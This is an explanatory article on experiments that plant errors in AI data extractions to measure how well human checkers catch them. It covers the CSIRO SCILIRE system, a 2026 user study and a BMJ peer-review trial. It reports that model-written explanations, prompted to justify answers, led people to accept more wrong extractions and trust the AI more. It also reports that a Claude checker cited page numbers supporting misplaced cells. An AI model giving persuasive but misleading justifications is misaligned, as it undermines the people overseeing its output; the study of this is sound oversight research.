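# How people check AI-extracted answers from scientific articles: experiments with injected errors

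## Why people check AI extractions, and why researchers inject errors

In AI data extraction, an AI system, today usually a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT, reads documents and enters particular facts from them in a table. When scientists use it on research articles, each article fills one or more rows, each column is a *field* such as "location of the study", and the answer the system puts in a cell is an *extraction*. These systems make mistakes, so a person (the *checker*) usually compares the extractions with the articles before anyone relies on the table. To find out how many mistakes checkers catch, researchers run experiments in which they make some extractions wrong on purpose and record which ones the checkers accept.

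### The checking task

An agricultural scientist wanted to collect reports of which insects attack which plants from more than 6,000 documents, too many to process by hand. The scientist used SCILIRE, an extraction system from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Bölücü, Irons and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets*. A SCILIRE user uploads the articles and a list of column headings. The system fills in the table for a sample of at most ten documents, and the user checks the results, corrects them and discards irrelevant records. For each new article, the system finds the most similar article that the user has already corrected and gives its record to the language model as an example. The user checks roughly 50 to 100 documents this way, then runs the rest as one batch. The user can then keep checking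 or export the table as it is.

For each cell, SCILIRE shows a graded signal of how closely the extraction matches text somewhere in the article. It also uses BM25, a standard search formula, to retrieve three paragraphs that share words with the extraction, and prints the shared words in bold. The checker can consult the tables and figures that the software found in the PDF, or ask a language model for an explanation. These aids and the article itself make up the checker's *supporting information*.

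The aids can miss errors. The match signal is based on whether the extracted words appear in the article, so a country copied from the authors' postal address would match perfectly and could still be the wrong study location. The explanations are generated by prompting the model for the paragraph showing that the field has the extracted value, which assumes that such a paragraph exists. Some users opened the source PDF, while others preferred the suggested paragraphs.

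Much of the pressure to check AI extractions comes from *evidence synthesis*, which gathers all the studies on a question and combines their findings, as in systematic reviews. In November 2025, four organisations that publish such work (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) issued a joint statement. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows authors to use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the rigour of the review. They should use it "with human oversight", and they remain accountable for the result. They should also declare any AI that extracts data and describe any steps they took to verify its output, but the statement does not specify how much verification is enough.

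A Cochrane group that sets methods for rapid reviews was more explicit. Rapid reviews are abbreviated reviews in which one person often does work that two would normally share. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025) set out rules under which a human reviewer "must remain responsible for verifying all AI outputs and making final decisions".

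Both statements build on a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), which is still changing. The first version appeared in September 2024, and the second was published as three papers in summer 2025. Slides on the National Academies website mention two further updates. Flemyng and colleagues tell authors to use the latest version.

Neither statement specifies how many wrong answers the human check should catch. In slides on choosing an AI tool, Flemyng advises review teams to decide what performance is acceptable based on the likely impact of errors and the degree of human oversight. A team that follows this advice may accept a weaker tool because a person will check its output. Whether that is sensible depends on what the person catches, and Gartlehner and colleagues themselves concede that human oversight is fallible.

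### What a checker decides

"Checking" covers several tasks that an experimenter has to distinguish. One is the *veracity judgment*, which is deciding whether an extraction is correct according to the source article. If the extraction is correct, one good passage is often enough to confirm it.

A table is incomplete if it lacks findings that the articles report. SCILIRE's biochemistry users were looking for rare documents that reported particular kinds of bioactivity, so most of their table was empty, and a finding that the system overlooked would have left one more blank among many. The supporting paragraphs are little help with a blank cell because the search for them starts from an extraction, so somebody has to read the article. Whole rows can go missing too. In the agriculture project, 42 articles yielded 96 records, and a checker who confirms every cell of two records may never learn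 that the article contained a third.

Correction is different again, since a checker can be sure that a dose is wrong and still fail to find the right one.

In practice, these jobs overlap. Suppose a trial took place in Kenya and Uganda and the extraction for "location of the study" is "Kenya". One checker will call that correct but incomplete, and another will call it wrong. Unless the experimenter has told both of them in advance how to treat partial answers, their disagreement comes from the instructions and doesn't show how carefully they read.

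### Why watching people work is not enough

The obvious way to study checking is to log what people do in a real project. Bölücü and colleagues did this in four projects. They compared the first round of checking with the last round of the pilot phase, when the language model could follow corrected examples.

| Project | Values edited, first round | Values edited, last round | Minutes per article, first round | Minutes per article, last round |
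|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 30% | 20% | 6 | 7 |
| Environmental studies | 35% | 3% | 13 | 3 |
| Biochemistry | 7% | 5% | 11 | 3 |
| Medical manufacturing | 12% | 25% | 6 | 9 |

(Bölücü and colleagues write that edits and time both fell in three of the four projects. By their own table the agriculture user's time rose slightly, so both fell in two.)

The environmental row stands out. The extractions may have improved so much that there was little left to fix, or the user may have begun to skim after a few good rounds. The same paper's benchmark tests give the first explanation some support, since extraction improved once the model had corrected examples, but an edit log would look the same in either case. The log also doesn't distinguish factual corrections from changes in wording.

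An edit shows only what the checker noticed. Suppose two people each check a hundred cells and correctly reject ten. If the first table had ten wrong answers and the second had forty, the first person caught every error and the second missed thirty. Telling the two checkers apart requires knowing which answers were wrong, but if anyone already knew that, the tables wouldn't have needed checking.

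One remedy is to have experts extract everything again and treat their version as the truth. This is slow, and experts can make mistakes too. Gartlehner and colleagues cite research in which up to 50% of the data elements that people extracted contained errors, depending on their experience and the difficulty of the topic. If an expert and the AI disagree, that is a reason to check the article again, since the expert may be wrong.

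Even with trustworthy reference answers, an experimenter who doesn't inject errors can study only *natural errors*, the ones the AI system happened to make, and a good system may make too few. Natural errors also vary in how hard they are to find. A wrong country may contradict the first line of the methods section, while a wrong sample size may be detectable only from a table footnote. If one checker's articles contain mostly easy errors and another's mostly hard ones, the experimenter can learn little about the checkers by comparing their scores.

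### Injecting errors, and counting what gets through

An *injected error* is a wrong answer that the experimenter deliberately puts among the extractions. The experimenter starts with extractions known to be right, replaces a chosen number of them with wrong ones, and records which were replaced. Checkers then mark each answer as correct or incorrect without seeing that record. This way, the experimenter knows the *error rate* (the share of answers shown that are wrong) and can give every checker the same errors to find.

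Three measures follow directly from the key:

- The **detection rate** is the share of wrong answers that the checker marks as incorrect.
- The **false rejection rate** is the share of right answers that the checker marks as incorrect.
- The **acceptance rate** is the share of all answers, right and wrong, that the checker marks as correct.

Suppose there are ten answers, four wrong and six right. Ana rejects three of the wrong answers and one of the right ones. Her detection rate is 3/4, or 75%, and her false rejection rate is 1/6, or about 17%. She has accepted one wrong answer and five right ones, so her acceptance rate is 6/10, or 60%. Here she is beside three other checkers of the same ten answers:

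| Checker | Wrong answers rejected (of 4) | Right answers rejected (of 6) | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 75% | 17% | 60% |
| Ben | 4 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Chloe | 0 | 4 | 0% | 67% | 60% |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Ben makes no mistakes and Chloe's checking does more harm than good, yet they accept the same number of answers, so the acceptance rate alone is misleading. The detection rate alone would also mislead, because a checker who rejected all ten answers would score 100% while rejecting six correct ones.

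The example also shows, in a line of algebra, what is missing when one only watches. Write *e* for the error rate, *D* for the detection rate, *F* for the false rejection rate and *A* for the acceptance rate. Then

A = e(1 − D) + (1 − e)(1 − F).

For Ana this gives 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.833, which is 0.6. In ordinary work an observer sees only *A* and cannot work out *e*, *D* and *F* from one equation. An experimenter who has the key knows *e* and can count *D* and *F* directly.

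All this depends on the answer key being correct. If one of the six answers marked correct contains a natural error and a checker rejects it, the experimenter will wrongly record a false rejection. Experimenters therefore need to verify the unaltered answers as carefully as the altered ones, and the high error rates in human extraction suggest that one quick reading is not enough.

### An older use of the method: peer review at the BMJ

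Researchers were planting errors in scientific texts long before language models could process them. The best-known case is a trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal, that tested whether training improves peer reviewers' work (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*). The researchers took three published papers, each describing a randomised trial of a way of organising clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and the references to place, and inserted nine major and five minor errors.

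Of 1,256 reviewers the team assessed, 609 agreed to take part. Everyone reviewed the first paper. One group then attended a full day of training, a second received a self-study package by post, and a control group got neither. The second paper followed two to three months after the training and the third about six months later. Two researchers independently counted the major errors reported in each review, without knowing who had written it or which group the reviewer was in. Their counts agreed closely.

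*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, breaks the results down by error. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the first, second and third papers, or 29%, 30% and 33%. According to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a commentary on academic publishing, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found on average about one of the five minor errors. Reviewers varied a lot in how many major errors they found, with a standard deviation of 1.9 around the average of 2.58. Dropout may partly explain the small rise from the first paper to the third, because the reviewers who left after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67).

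Because every group faced the same planted errors, the trial could also measure how much training helped. On the second paper, the self-study group found 3.14 major errors on average and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the controls. The gap was smaller on the third paper and no longer statistically significant after adjustment for reviewers' initial performance. A later Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

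Reviewers may have noticed some of the errors they did not report. As the 2004 report acknowledges, a reviewer who has found enough faults to reject a paper has little reason to list more. But stopping early cannot explain all the unreported errors. In the 2008 analysis, reviewers who rejected a paper reported more errors than those who did not, and fewer than 40% of the latter mentioned the biased randomisation, the error that reviewers caught most often. Reviewers also knew that the papers were part of a study, and a few found the published originals, guessed what had happened and looked harder.

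The figure of about 30% should not be applied to extraction checking. A peer reviewer has to notice, unprompted, that something in a manuscript is unsound or missing. A checker has one short answer and the article it came from, which should be easier. The verdicts also differ. On the second paper, 76% of the control group correctly recommended rejection, although they found on average fewer than a quarter of the major errors. A reviewer can therefore reach the right overall verdict despite missing many errors, but each cell in a table needs its own verdict, and any wrong answer the checker accepts stays in the dataset.

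The BMJ trial also had no measure comparable to the false rejection rate. All three manuscripts contained planted errors, and none of the outcome measures counted complaints about sound passages, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have scored well on detection. Experiments on extraction checking can measure both detection and false rejection, because the experimenter can mix right and wrong answers and ask for a judgment on each, as CSIRO researchers did in a 2026 user study.

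## One experiment from start to finish

*To Believe or Not To Believe*, the CSIRO study, is a March 2026 manuscript that examines how different kinds of supporting information affect a checker's work. Irons, Cooper and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on SCILIRE, asked 162 people to check 15 extractions each. On average, 30% of the extractions were wrong.

Existing tools give the checker different kinds of support. Search services such as Perplexity link to the full source, while Elicit, a commercial product that fills tables from research papers, shows passages that closely match its answer. Other systems have a language model write an explanation of why the answer is right. Irons and colleagues gave each kind of support to a separate group. They asked whether the two shorter kinds, passages and explanations, saved time and effort, made people's judgments worse, or changed how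 far people relied on the AI and trusted it.

### The articles and the answers

The three source texts were popular science articles, not research papers. They came from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. The participants were members of the public, so the team needed texts they could follow without scientific training. Each article was about a threatened animal. The researchers hoped these animals would be unfamiliar enough that participants would have to consult the supporting information.

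One of the three articles, *A surprisingly effective way to save the capercaillie* (Sutherland, Bamber and Lambin, 2025), describes an experiment to protect a rare Scottish grouse by feeding the animals that eat its eggs. Another, The Conversation's *We tracked one of Australia’s most endangered birds into strange new habitat* (2025), is about the plains-wanderer in South Australia. The third covers the discovery of Leadbeater's possum in New South Wales. The capercaillie article has roughly 900 words and no methods section or results tables, so it takes a few minutes to read in full.

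The researchers chose five fields for which all three articles contained an answer: location of the study, digital technology used, threats to the animal, main finding and recommended actions. GPT-OSS:20B, a language model that OpenAI has released for anyone to download, filled in all 15 cells from the articles. One researcher checked the answers and judged them all accurate. The team shortened four of them without changing their meaning.

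This left the experiment without a single natural error. The team therefore asked the same model for "plausible but incorrect answers" to every field, and one researcher edited these to match the right answers in format and level of detail. Each of the 15 cells now had a right version and a wrong one. Here, in shortened form, are both versions for the capercaillie article:

| Field | Right answer | Wrong answer |
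|---|---|---|
| Location of the study | Scotland, United Kingdom | Alberta, Canada |
| Digital technology used | Camera traps | Drones with thermal-imaging cameras |
| Threats to the animal | Pine martens and other predators; changes in spring weather; loss of eggs and chicks | Logging, road traffic and feral pigs |
| Main finding | Feeding predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130% | Feeding predators raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70% |
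| Recommended actions | Feed predators across the Cairngorms estates as part of the capercaillie emergency plan | Seasonal feeding stations, fewer permits to hunt predators, and a public education campaign |

Some of these errors take more work to check than others. The capercaillie article mentions Scotland early on, so a reader can reject Alberta at once. To reject the wrong list of threats, the reader has to check that the text never mentions logging, traffic or pigs. The wrong main finding describes the right experiment, so the reader has to notice that the article reports neither a 35% rise nor a 70% drop.

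The recommended actions are the least clear. Sutherland and colleagues write that feeding predators is already a key element of the Scottish government's emergency plan and will probably spread to all the relevant Cairngorms estates by 2026. That is closer to a forecast than a recommendation, so a strict checker might hesitate over the answer counted as right. The wrong answer begins with feeding stations in the Cairngorms, which is nearly true, and only the permits and the campaign are wrong.

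### The three groups

The team recruited participants through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. All of them were based in the United States, their average age was about 41, and they earned $12 an hour for a task that took 17 minutes on average. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups of 54:

- The **article group** could open the full article as a PDF and search it, scroll through it and zoom in. Irons and colleagues label this group "PDF".
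- The **passage group** saw three paragraphs from the article, which BM25 had ranked as the closest match to the extraction and the name of its field. The paper's label is "TopK", for the top *k* search results, with *k* set to three.
- The **explanation group** saw a text in which a language model discussed whether the extraction was correct. The paper's label is "LLM".

The passage and explanation groups could not open the article, so they had no way to look further if the text they were given didn't show whether an answer was correct. The researchers told the explanation group that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact the explanations came from the same model as the extractions, and the researchers had prompted it to justify each answer.

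### A single trial

A participant in the passage group starts on the capercaillie article. The screen shows a table with five extractions. The participant knows from the instructions that an AI system produced them and that the task is to judge whether each is correct. The extraction in the location field is "Alberta, Canada". The participant clicks an information button beside it, and a side panel opens with three paragraphs from the article. After reading them, the participant clicks a cross for "incorrect" (a tick would mean "correct"). The question "How sure are you?" then appears, and the participant picks a number from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very sure).

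After this trial, the participant works through the other four extractions in any order, then clicks "Continue" to go to the next article. Each participant makes 15 veracity judgments across the three articles. The procedure is the same in the other two groups except for what appears in the side panel.

Participants then filled out a questionnaire. They rated their trust from 1 to 7, answering three questions about the AI that had produced the answers and three about the supporting information. They rated mental demand, effort, frustration and how successful they thought they had been from 0 to 20, using four questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a widely used workload questionnaire. They also rated how useful the supporting information was and how easy it was to use, from 1 to 5.

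The researchers measured *accuracy* as the share of all 15 judgments that were right, counting both right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. They calculated response time from correct judgments only. They left out articles on which a participant seemed not to have used the supporting information, and replaced participants for whom this happened on two or more articles.

### The published results

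These are the averages that Irons and colleagues report for the three groups:

| Measure | Article group | Passage group | Explanation group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time (seconds) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 | Yes |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% | No (p = .08) |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | No |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% | Yes |
| Trust in the AI answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 | Yes |
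| Trust in the supporting information (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | No |
| Workload (0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 | Yes |
| Usefulness (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Ease of use (1–5) | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column means that differences at least this large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the kind of support had no effect. The paper measures the size of a difference with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

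The passage group needed 28% less time per correct judgment than the article group (d = 0.62), and the explanation group needed 45% less (d = 0.98). The explanation group was also faster than the passage group (d = 0.47). Both groups reported a workload about two points lower than the article group did, and found their supporting information easier to use. In ratings of usefulness, the only significant difference was between the explanation group and the article group.

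Accuracy fell slightly, from an average of 12.9 correct judgments out of 15 in the article group to 12.5 in the second group and 12.1 in the explanation group. The difference of almost five percentage points between the first and last groups wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the groups were equally accurate. A larger study might have confirmed the difference.

The problem with the explanations showed up only in the acceptance rates. Participants who saw explanations finished sooner, were as confident in their judgments as the other participants and lost little accuracy, so those three measures alone would have made explanations look like the best aid.

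### The wrong answers that people accepted

About 70% of the extractions were right, so a checker who judged every one correctly would accept about 70%. The article group accepted 71.5%, close to that benchmark. The explanation group accepted 86.5%, far above it (d = 1.92), and the passage group accepted 64.7%, somewhat below it (d = 0.38). The explanation group also accepted many more extractions than the article group (d = 1.34) and the passage group (d = 1.90).

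Irons and colleagues also report "accuracy on incorrect answers", which is the detection rate. The explanation group had a much lower rate than the article group (d = 1.18) and the passage group (d = 1.78). The kind of support accounted for 32% of the variation between participants in how many wrong answers they caught. The paper shows the detection rates only as bars in a graph, but readers can estimate them from the accuracy and acceptance figures.

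Overall accuracy reflected little of this because most of the answers were right. A participant who ticked all 15 boxes without reading anything would have had an accuracy of about 70%. People in the explanation group accepted most of the right answers, which kept their accuracy up even though they also accepted wrong ones.

The paper's summaries of its results are a little confusing. According to the discussion section, both aids sped up the work "without negatively affecting" accuracy, but according to the conclusion, heavy reliance on the explanations was a "detriment" to accuracy. These can both be true if the first refers to all the answers and the second to the wrong ones, but someone who read only the discussion would think better of the explanations than someone who read only the conclusion.

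The explanation group didn't trust its explanations any more than the article group trusted the article, but it did trust the AI that had produced the extractions more, by 1.3 points on the seven-point scale (d = 0.97). The extractions had the same error rate in every group, so the explanations shown beside the answers raised trust in the extraction system.

Across all 162 participants, those who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Trust in the supporting information had no such relationship with acceptance. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who had accepted most of the answers concluded that the AI must be good. They add that greater trust may in turn make people less critical of the next answer. Participants completed the questionnaire after making all their judgments, so the data can't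 show whether trust came first.

### Slips in the reported statistics

Several details in the paper are misprinted. None changes a conclusion, but they could trip up anyone who wants to reuse the numbers.

The sentence reporting that the explanation group was worse at detecting errors compares the "LLM" condition with "both the PDF" and "LLM", which would compare that group with itself. The second "LLM" should be TopK, the passage group, because it is the only group left.

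The correlation between trust and acceptance comes with 106 *degrees of freedom*, a number that depends on how many people are in the analysis. For a correlation it is the number of people minus two, so 162 participants give 160. (The figure of 106 is right for comparisons between two groups of 54, which probably explains how it got there.) The reported test statistic confirms this. For a correlation *r* with *df* degrees of freedom,

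t = r × √df / √(1 − r²).

With r = 0.57, this gives about 8.78 for 160 degrees of freedom, exactly the value in the paper, and about 7.14 for 106.

A similar mistake affects the comparison of simple and more complex answers. The paper reports two of the tests as F(2, 159). The first number should be one less than the number of categories compared, which is 1 because there were two types of answer. The effect sizes printed next to these tests are correct only if the number is 1.

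### Short answers and summaries

Irons and colleagues then divided the fields into two types. Location and digital technology have *simple* answers, which name a single thing. Threats, main finding and recommended actions have *synthesized* answers, the researchers' term for lists or summaries that may draw on several parts of the article. An earlier interview study had found that people struggle most to check complex answers, and the researchers suspected that a short aid might leave out information a checker needs.

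Participants were less accurate and less confident on synthesized answers than on simple ones. The three groups were about equally accurate on simple answers, but on synthesized answers the article group was more accurate than the explanation group (d = 0.57). The article group also scored higher than the passage group on synthesized answers, but that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = .08).

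Acceptance followed the same pattern, only more strongly:

| Comparison of acceptance rates | Simple answers | Synthesized answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation group against article group | No significant difference | Explanation group higher, d = 1.46 |
| Explanation group against passage group | Explanation group higher, d = 0.51 | Explanation group higher, d = 2.05 |
| Passage group against article group | No significant difference | Passage group lower, d = 0.57 |

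So most of the extra acceptance in the explanation group came from lists and summaries. But people in every group were less confident about synthesized answers, and the size of that gap did not differ significantly with the kind of support.

Irons and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and say that further work needs to confirm it. It rests on few errors. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the fields, each participant saw on average fewer than two wrong simple answers and fewer than three wrong synthesized ones. The two types also differed in more than complexity, and the synthesized errors may simply have been less obvious. "Alberta, Canada" is a blatant error in an article about Scotland, whereas the wrong recommended actions are partly right.

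### How the researchers explain the results

Irons and colleagues turn to older research on automation, which distinguishes between machines that gather information for a person, such as relevant instrument readings, and machines that recommend what to do. Automated information gathering often improves performance. But automated decision-making can leave people less engaged and less informed about the situation, which makes them worse at noticing the machine's mistakes and recovering from them.

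The two aids fit this distinction fairly well. Participants given passages still had to compare the text with the extraction and reach a verdict, whereas the explanations usually came with a verdict that participants could simply accept. On this account, the explanation group missed errors because they relied on the aid for the judgment they were supposed to make themselves. The researchers suggest that participants may also have accepted the AI's answer to avoid effort when it was hard to check.

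Irons and colleagues are less sure why the passage group's acceptance rate was low, and they say their explanation is speculation. Three paragraphs may not be enough to confirm a list or summary, and people who could not confirm an answer may have preferred to reject it.

I think the main interpretation is at most plausible, because the experiment did not compare aids that differed only in whether they recommended a decision.

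The passages were quoted from the article, while the explanations were written by a model instructed to defend the answer. People may have missed errors because the explanations included a verdict, or because their content was misleading. An earlier experiment by Si and colleagues (2024), which the paper cites, has the same ambiguity. In that experiment, people who checked claims using a language model's explanations were more likely to accept false claims when the explanations supported them.

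Irons and colleagues recommend retrieved passages as a good compromise between speed and accuracy for simple answers, and suggest that the full article may be better for complex ones. The second suggestion has weaker support, because the article group's advantage over the passage group on synthesized answers was not significant. They also propose giving checkers several kinds of support and letting them choose, an approach the experiment didn't test.

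### The limits the researchers state

Irons and colleagues name three main limitations. The first is that the participants were members of the public checking popular articles for a small payment, so they had little stake in the quality of the dataset. Professional data curators know how their source documents are organised and care about the result, so they might be less willing to go along with an explanation. The researchers note that novices do some real curation work, for example in genomics projects that involve students and volunteers, but they want to see the findings tested with experts on real documents.

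Each participant also had only one kind of support, which made it possible to compare the three kinds. But people using a real system can often read an explanation and then open the article to check it. The experiment can't show how often they would do that, or how many more errors they would catch by doing it.

Finally, the study tested only one style of explanation, which recommended a decision. A model could instead present evidence and let the checker decide, or write a *contrastive* explanation, which gives the case for and against an answer. According to Irons and colleagues, contrastive explanations have shown promise in research on checking claims, though they may reduce *over-reliance* (accepting wrong AI answers) without eliminating it.

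## Writing the wrong answers

A typical participant in the CSIRO study saw only four or five wrong answers, so the results depended heavily on how the researchers had written those answers. Everyone rejects an absurd answer, whatever supporting information they have. If a wrong answer is arguably right, a careful checker who accepts it is recorded as having missed an error.

### Establishing the right answers

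The experimenter first chooses fields that every article answers, as Irons and colleagues did. When an article has no information on a field, the correct extraction is a blank, and to reject any other answer, a checker has to establish that the information is nowhere in the text. An experimenter can include such cases on purpose but should analyse them separately.

Two people should then read each article and independently write down the right answers. The CSIRO team had only one author do this, which is easier to defend for short popular articles than for research papers. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, used one reviewer's extractions as their reference and had a second person check them. They still concluded that future evaluations need double extraction.

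Borrowing an existing answer key can be worse than relying on one reader. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice what is missing from notes of medical consultations. The team compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. The standard was strict, since a good clinical note can leave things out. Even so, treating the notes as the truth would have penalised checkers for correct answers, and the team built its answer key from the transcripts instead.

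If the two readers disagree, a third can help them settle it. Sometimes they disagree because the field is vague. One reader may give the capercaillie study's location as "Scotland" and the other as "the Cairngorms". The experimenter then has to define the field more tightly or drop it. Dropping every disputed field leaves an answer key both readers agree on, but makes the task easier than real extraction, where such disputes are common.

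### Asking a model for wrong answers

To generate plausible but incorrect answers, Irons and colleagues reused the prompt that had produced the right ones and added a reminder that the data should be "wrong in a realistic way". This is quick, and the wrong answers have the same format as the right ones. But the prompt doesn't specify the kind of error, and some of the wrong answers for the capercaillie article are much harder to spot than others.

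The wrong answer "Alberta, Canada" is easy to reject, but someone who reads for the gist will accept the wrong main finding, because it names the real intervention and gets the direction of the effect right. An answer saying that nest predation fell "from 53% to 32%" would be even harder to catch, because it differs from the right answer (53% to 22%) by a single digit.

An experimenter who wants to control the difficulty can ask the model for a particular error. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) used a prompt that told the model to swap one entity for another, log exactly what it had swapped, and rate how hard the error would be for a general reader to spot. The log makes the edit easy to verify, but the difficulty rating is a guess until people have tried the item.

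A person then edits the wrong answers to match the right ones in length, format and specificity. Length matters because sound and hallucinated answers can differ systematically in length (a *hallucination* is content that a language model has made up or that its source doesn't support). *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) documents such patterns in several datasets.

The right and wrong answers about the capercaillie are only roughly matched in length. The wrong list of threats has 11 words and the right one has 20, while the wrong recommended actions take up 25 words and the right ones 13. Since the longer answer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, length alone wouldn't have helped participants much. The paper prints the right location as "Scottland", and if participants saw that spelling, it might have misled them by making the right answer look more careless than the wrong one.

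The second reader should also confirm that each wrong answer is wrong, because a model asked to invent a wrong answer can produce a correct one by accident. A few people then work through the items in a pilot and explain each rejection. Their explanations can reveal wording that hints at which answers are wrong, or an objection to a "right" answer that both readers overlooked.

### Kinds of error

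Different errors require different work from the checker. The examples below are all about the capercaillie article. The one with drones comes from the CSIRO materials, and the rest are made up for illustration.

| Kind of error | Example | What the checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Technology: "drones with thermal-imaging cameras" | Find the technology the team did use, or search for drones and find none |
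| Wrong number | Nest predation fell "from 53% to 32%" | Find the sentence and compare each figure |
| Value from another study or field | Location: "South Australia", from the plains-wanderer article | Check that the value belongs to this study and answers this field |
| Overstatement | Feeding predators "ended nest predation" | Compare the strength of the claim with the result |
| Wrong synthesis | Chick numbers rose "because spring weather changed" | Work out how separate passages relate |
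| Omission | Threats: "pine martens and other predators", without the weather | Read enough of the article to make a list of one's own |

Small edits can produce most of these errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in scientific manuscripts by, for example, changing a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times, and "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods".

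Values from the wrong study or field deserve special care, because one slip in a spreadsheet can misplace dozens of them. Stewart-Evans and colleagues deliberately introduced such errors into a reviewer's extractions from ten sources on health and spatial planning. They swapped the contents of two columns, and they swapped rows so that text from one source appeared beside the name of another. They also changed the publication dates, listed the same type of policy objective for every source (wrong for seven of them) and inserted four random sentences.

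The checker in this test was a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found 2 of the 39 errors, a date and a random sentence. It missed all 40 cells with swapped content and cited page numbers to support them. This result is no evidence of how people would have done, but the design would work equally well with human checkers.

A swapped column is hard to catch by searching the article for the extracted text, because the text really is there. The checker has to ask whether it answers the field it appears under. A swapped row should be easier to catch, provided that the checker opens the right article. In either case the errors are connected, because someone who notices one misplaced cell will probably suspect its neighbours. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance what counts as one error. Stewart-Evans and colleagues must have counted each swap as one error, since the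 swaps alone affected more cells than their total of 39 errors.

Instructions can also change which errors people find. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judged a model's answers to questions about scholarly papers. At first they rarely noticed made-up citation details, and one expert caught some only because their own name was wrong. Once they had a list of error types to look for, certain kinds of hallucination were among the errors they reported most often. Experimenters who describe the planted errors to checkers are therefore measuring more alert checking than most tables get.

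### Partly right answers and omissions

A tick or a cross works well for an answer like "Alberta, Canada" but badly for one that is partly right. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) class such answers as minor errors, and give the example of a study set in Glasgow for which the model answered "a city in Scotland". Two reviewers at the UK Health Security Agency graded each extraction independently and then agreed on a grade, with a third person to resolve disputes. The reviewers rated most of the minor errors acceptable, reasoning that a human extractor might reasonably make them. With only a tick and a cross, one checker would accept the Glasgow answer and another would reject it, and both could defend their choice.

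A cross also doesn't show why the checker rejected an answer. Suppose someone rejects the incorrect main finding because they think the researchers never fed any predators. This will count as a detected error in the data, even though the checker misunderstood the article and missed the false figures.

One solution is to ask checkers to mark the wrong words as well as give a verdict. In *HalluScore* (2026), annotators who found a wrong detail in an otherwise sound answer left the overall label positive and recorded the faulty passage separately. An experimenter who did the same could see whether checkers had found the planted error, though each answer would take some extra time.

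Marking words doesn't help with an omission, because there are no wrong words to mark. If the extracted answer for threats is "pine martens and other predators", everything in it is true, so a checker who compares it with the article phrase by phrase will accept it.

Language models have particular trouble detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues gave model judges a note with an error and the same note without it, and recorded how often the judges scored the flawed one lower. The eight judge designs did so 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts, but 50% to 63% of the time for omissions, where chance is 50%. People may not share this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

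Omissions are also hard to create. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from a clinical note, 44% of their attempts failed verification, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Table cells are shorter, but one cell can still reveal what is missing from another. If a list of threats omits predators but the next cell reports that feeding predators protected the nests, the checker can notice the omission without opening the article.

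Experimenters who want to include omissions should therefore ask about them separately, with a question such as "Does this list leave out anything in the article?" Experimenters can instead exclude omissions and limit their conclusions to answers that contain something false.

### Checking that the wording doesn't give errors away

Editing by eye may not remove every clue to which answers are wrong, and Irons and colleagues report no test of whether their editing did. A simple test is to show a separate group of people the same tables without any supporting information and ask them to mark the answers with the same ticks and crosses.

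If the errors can't be detected without the article, people who don't have it should reject right and wrong answers equally often. If they instead reject 60% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, many of the errors can be detected without it. A detection rate of 75% among people who do have the article is then much weaker evidence that they checked the answers against it. General knowledge can produce the same gap as clumsy wording, and the experimenter would want to know about either. For example, someone who knows that capercaillie live in Scotland can reject the answer "Alberta" without reading the article.

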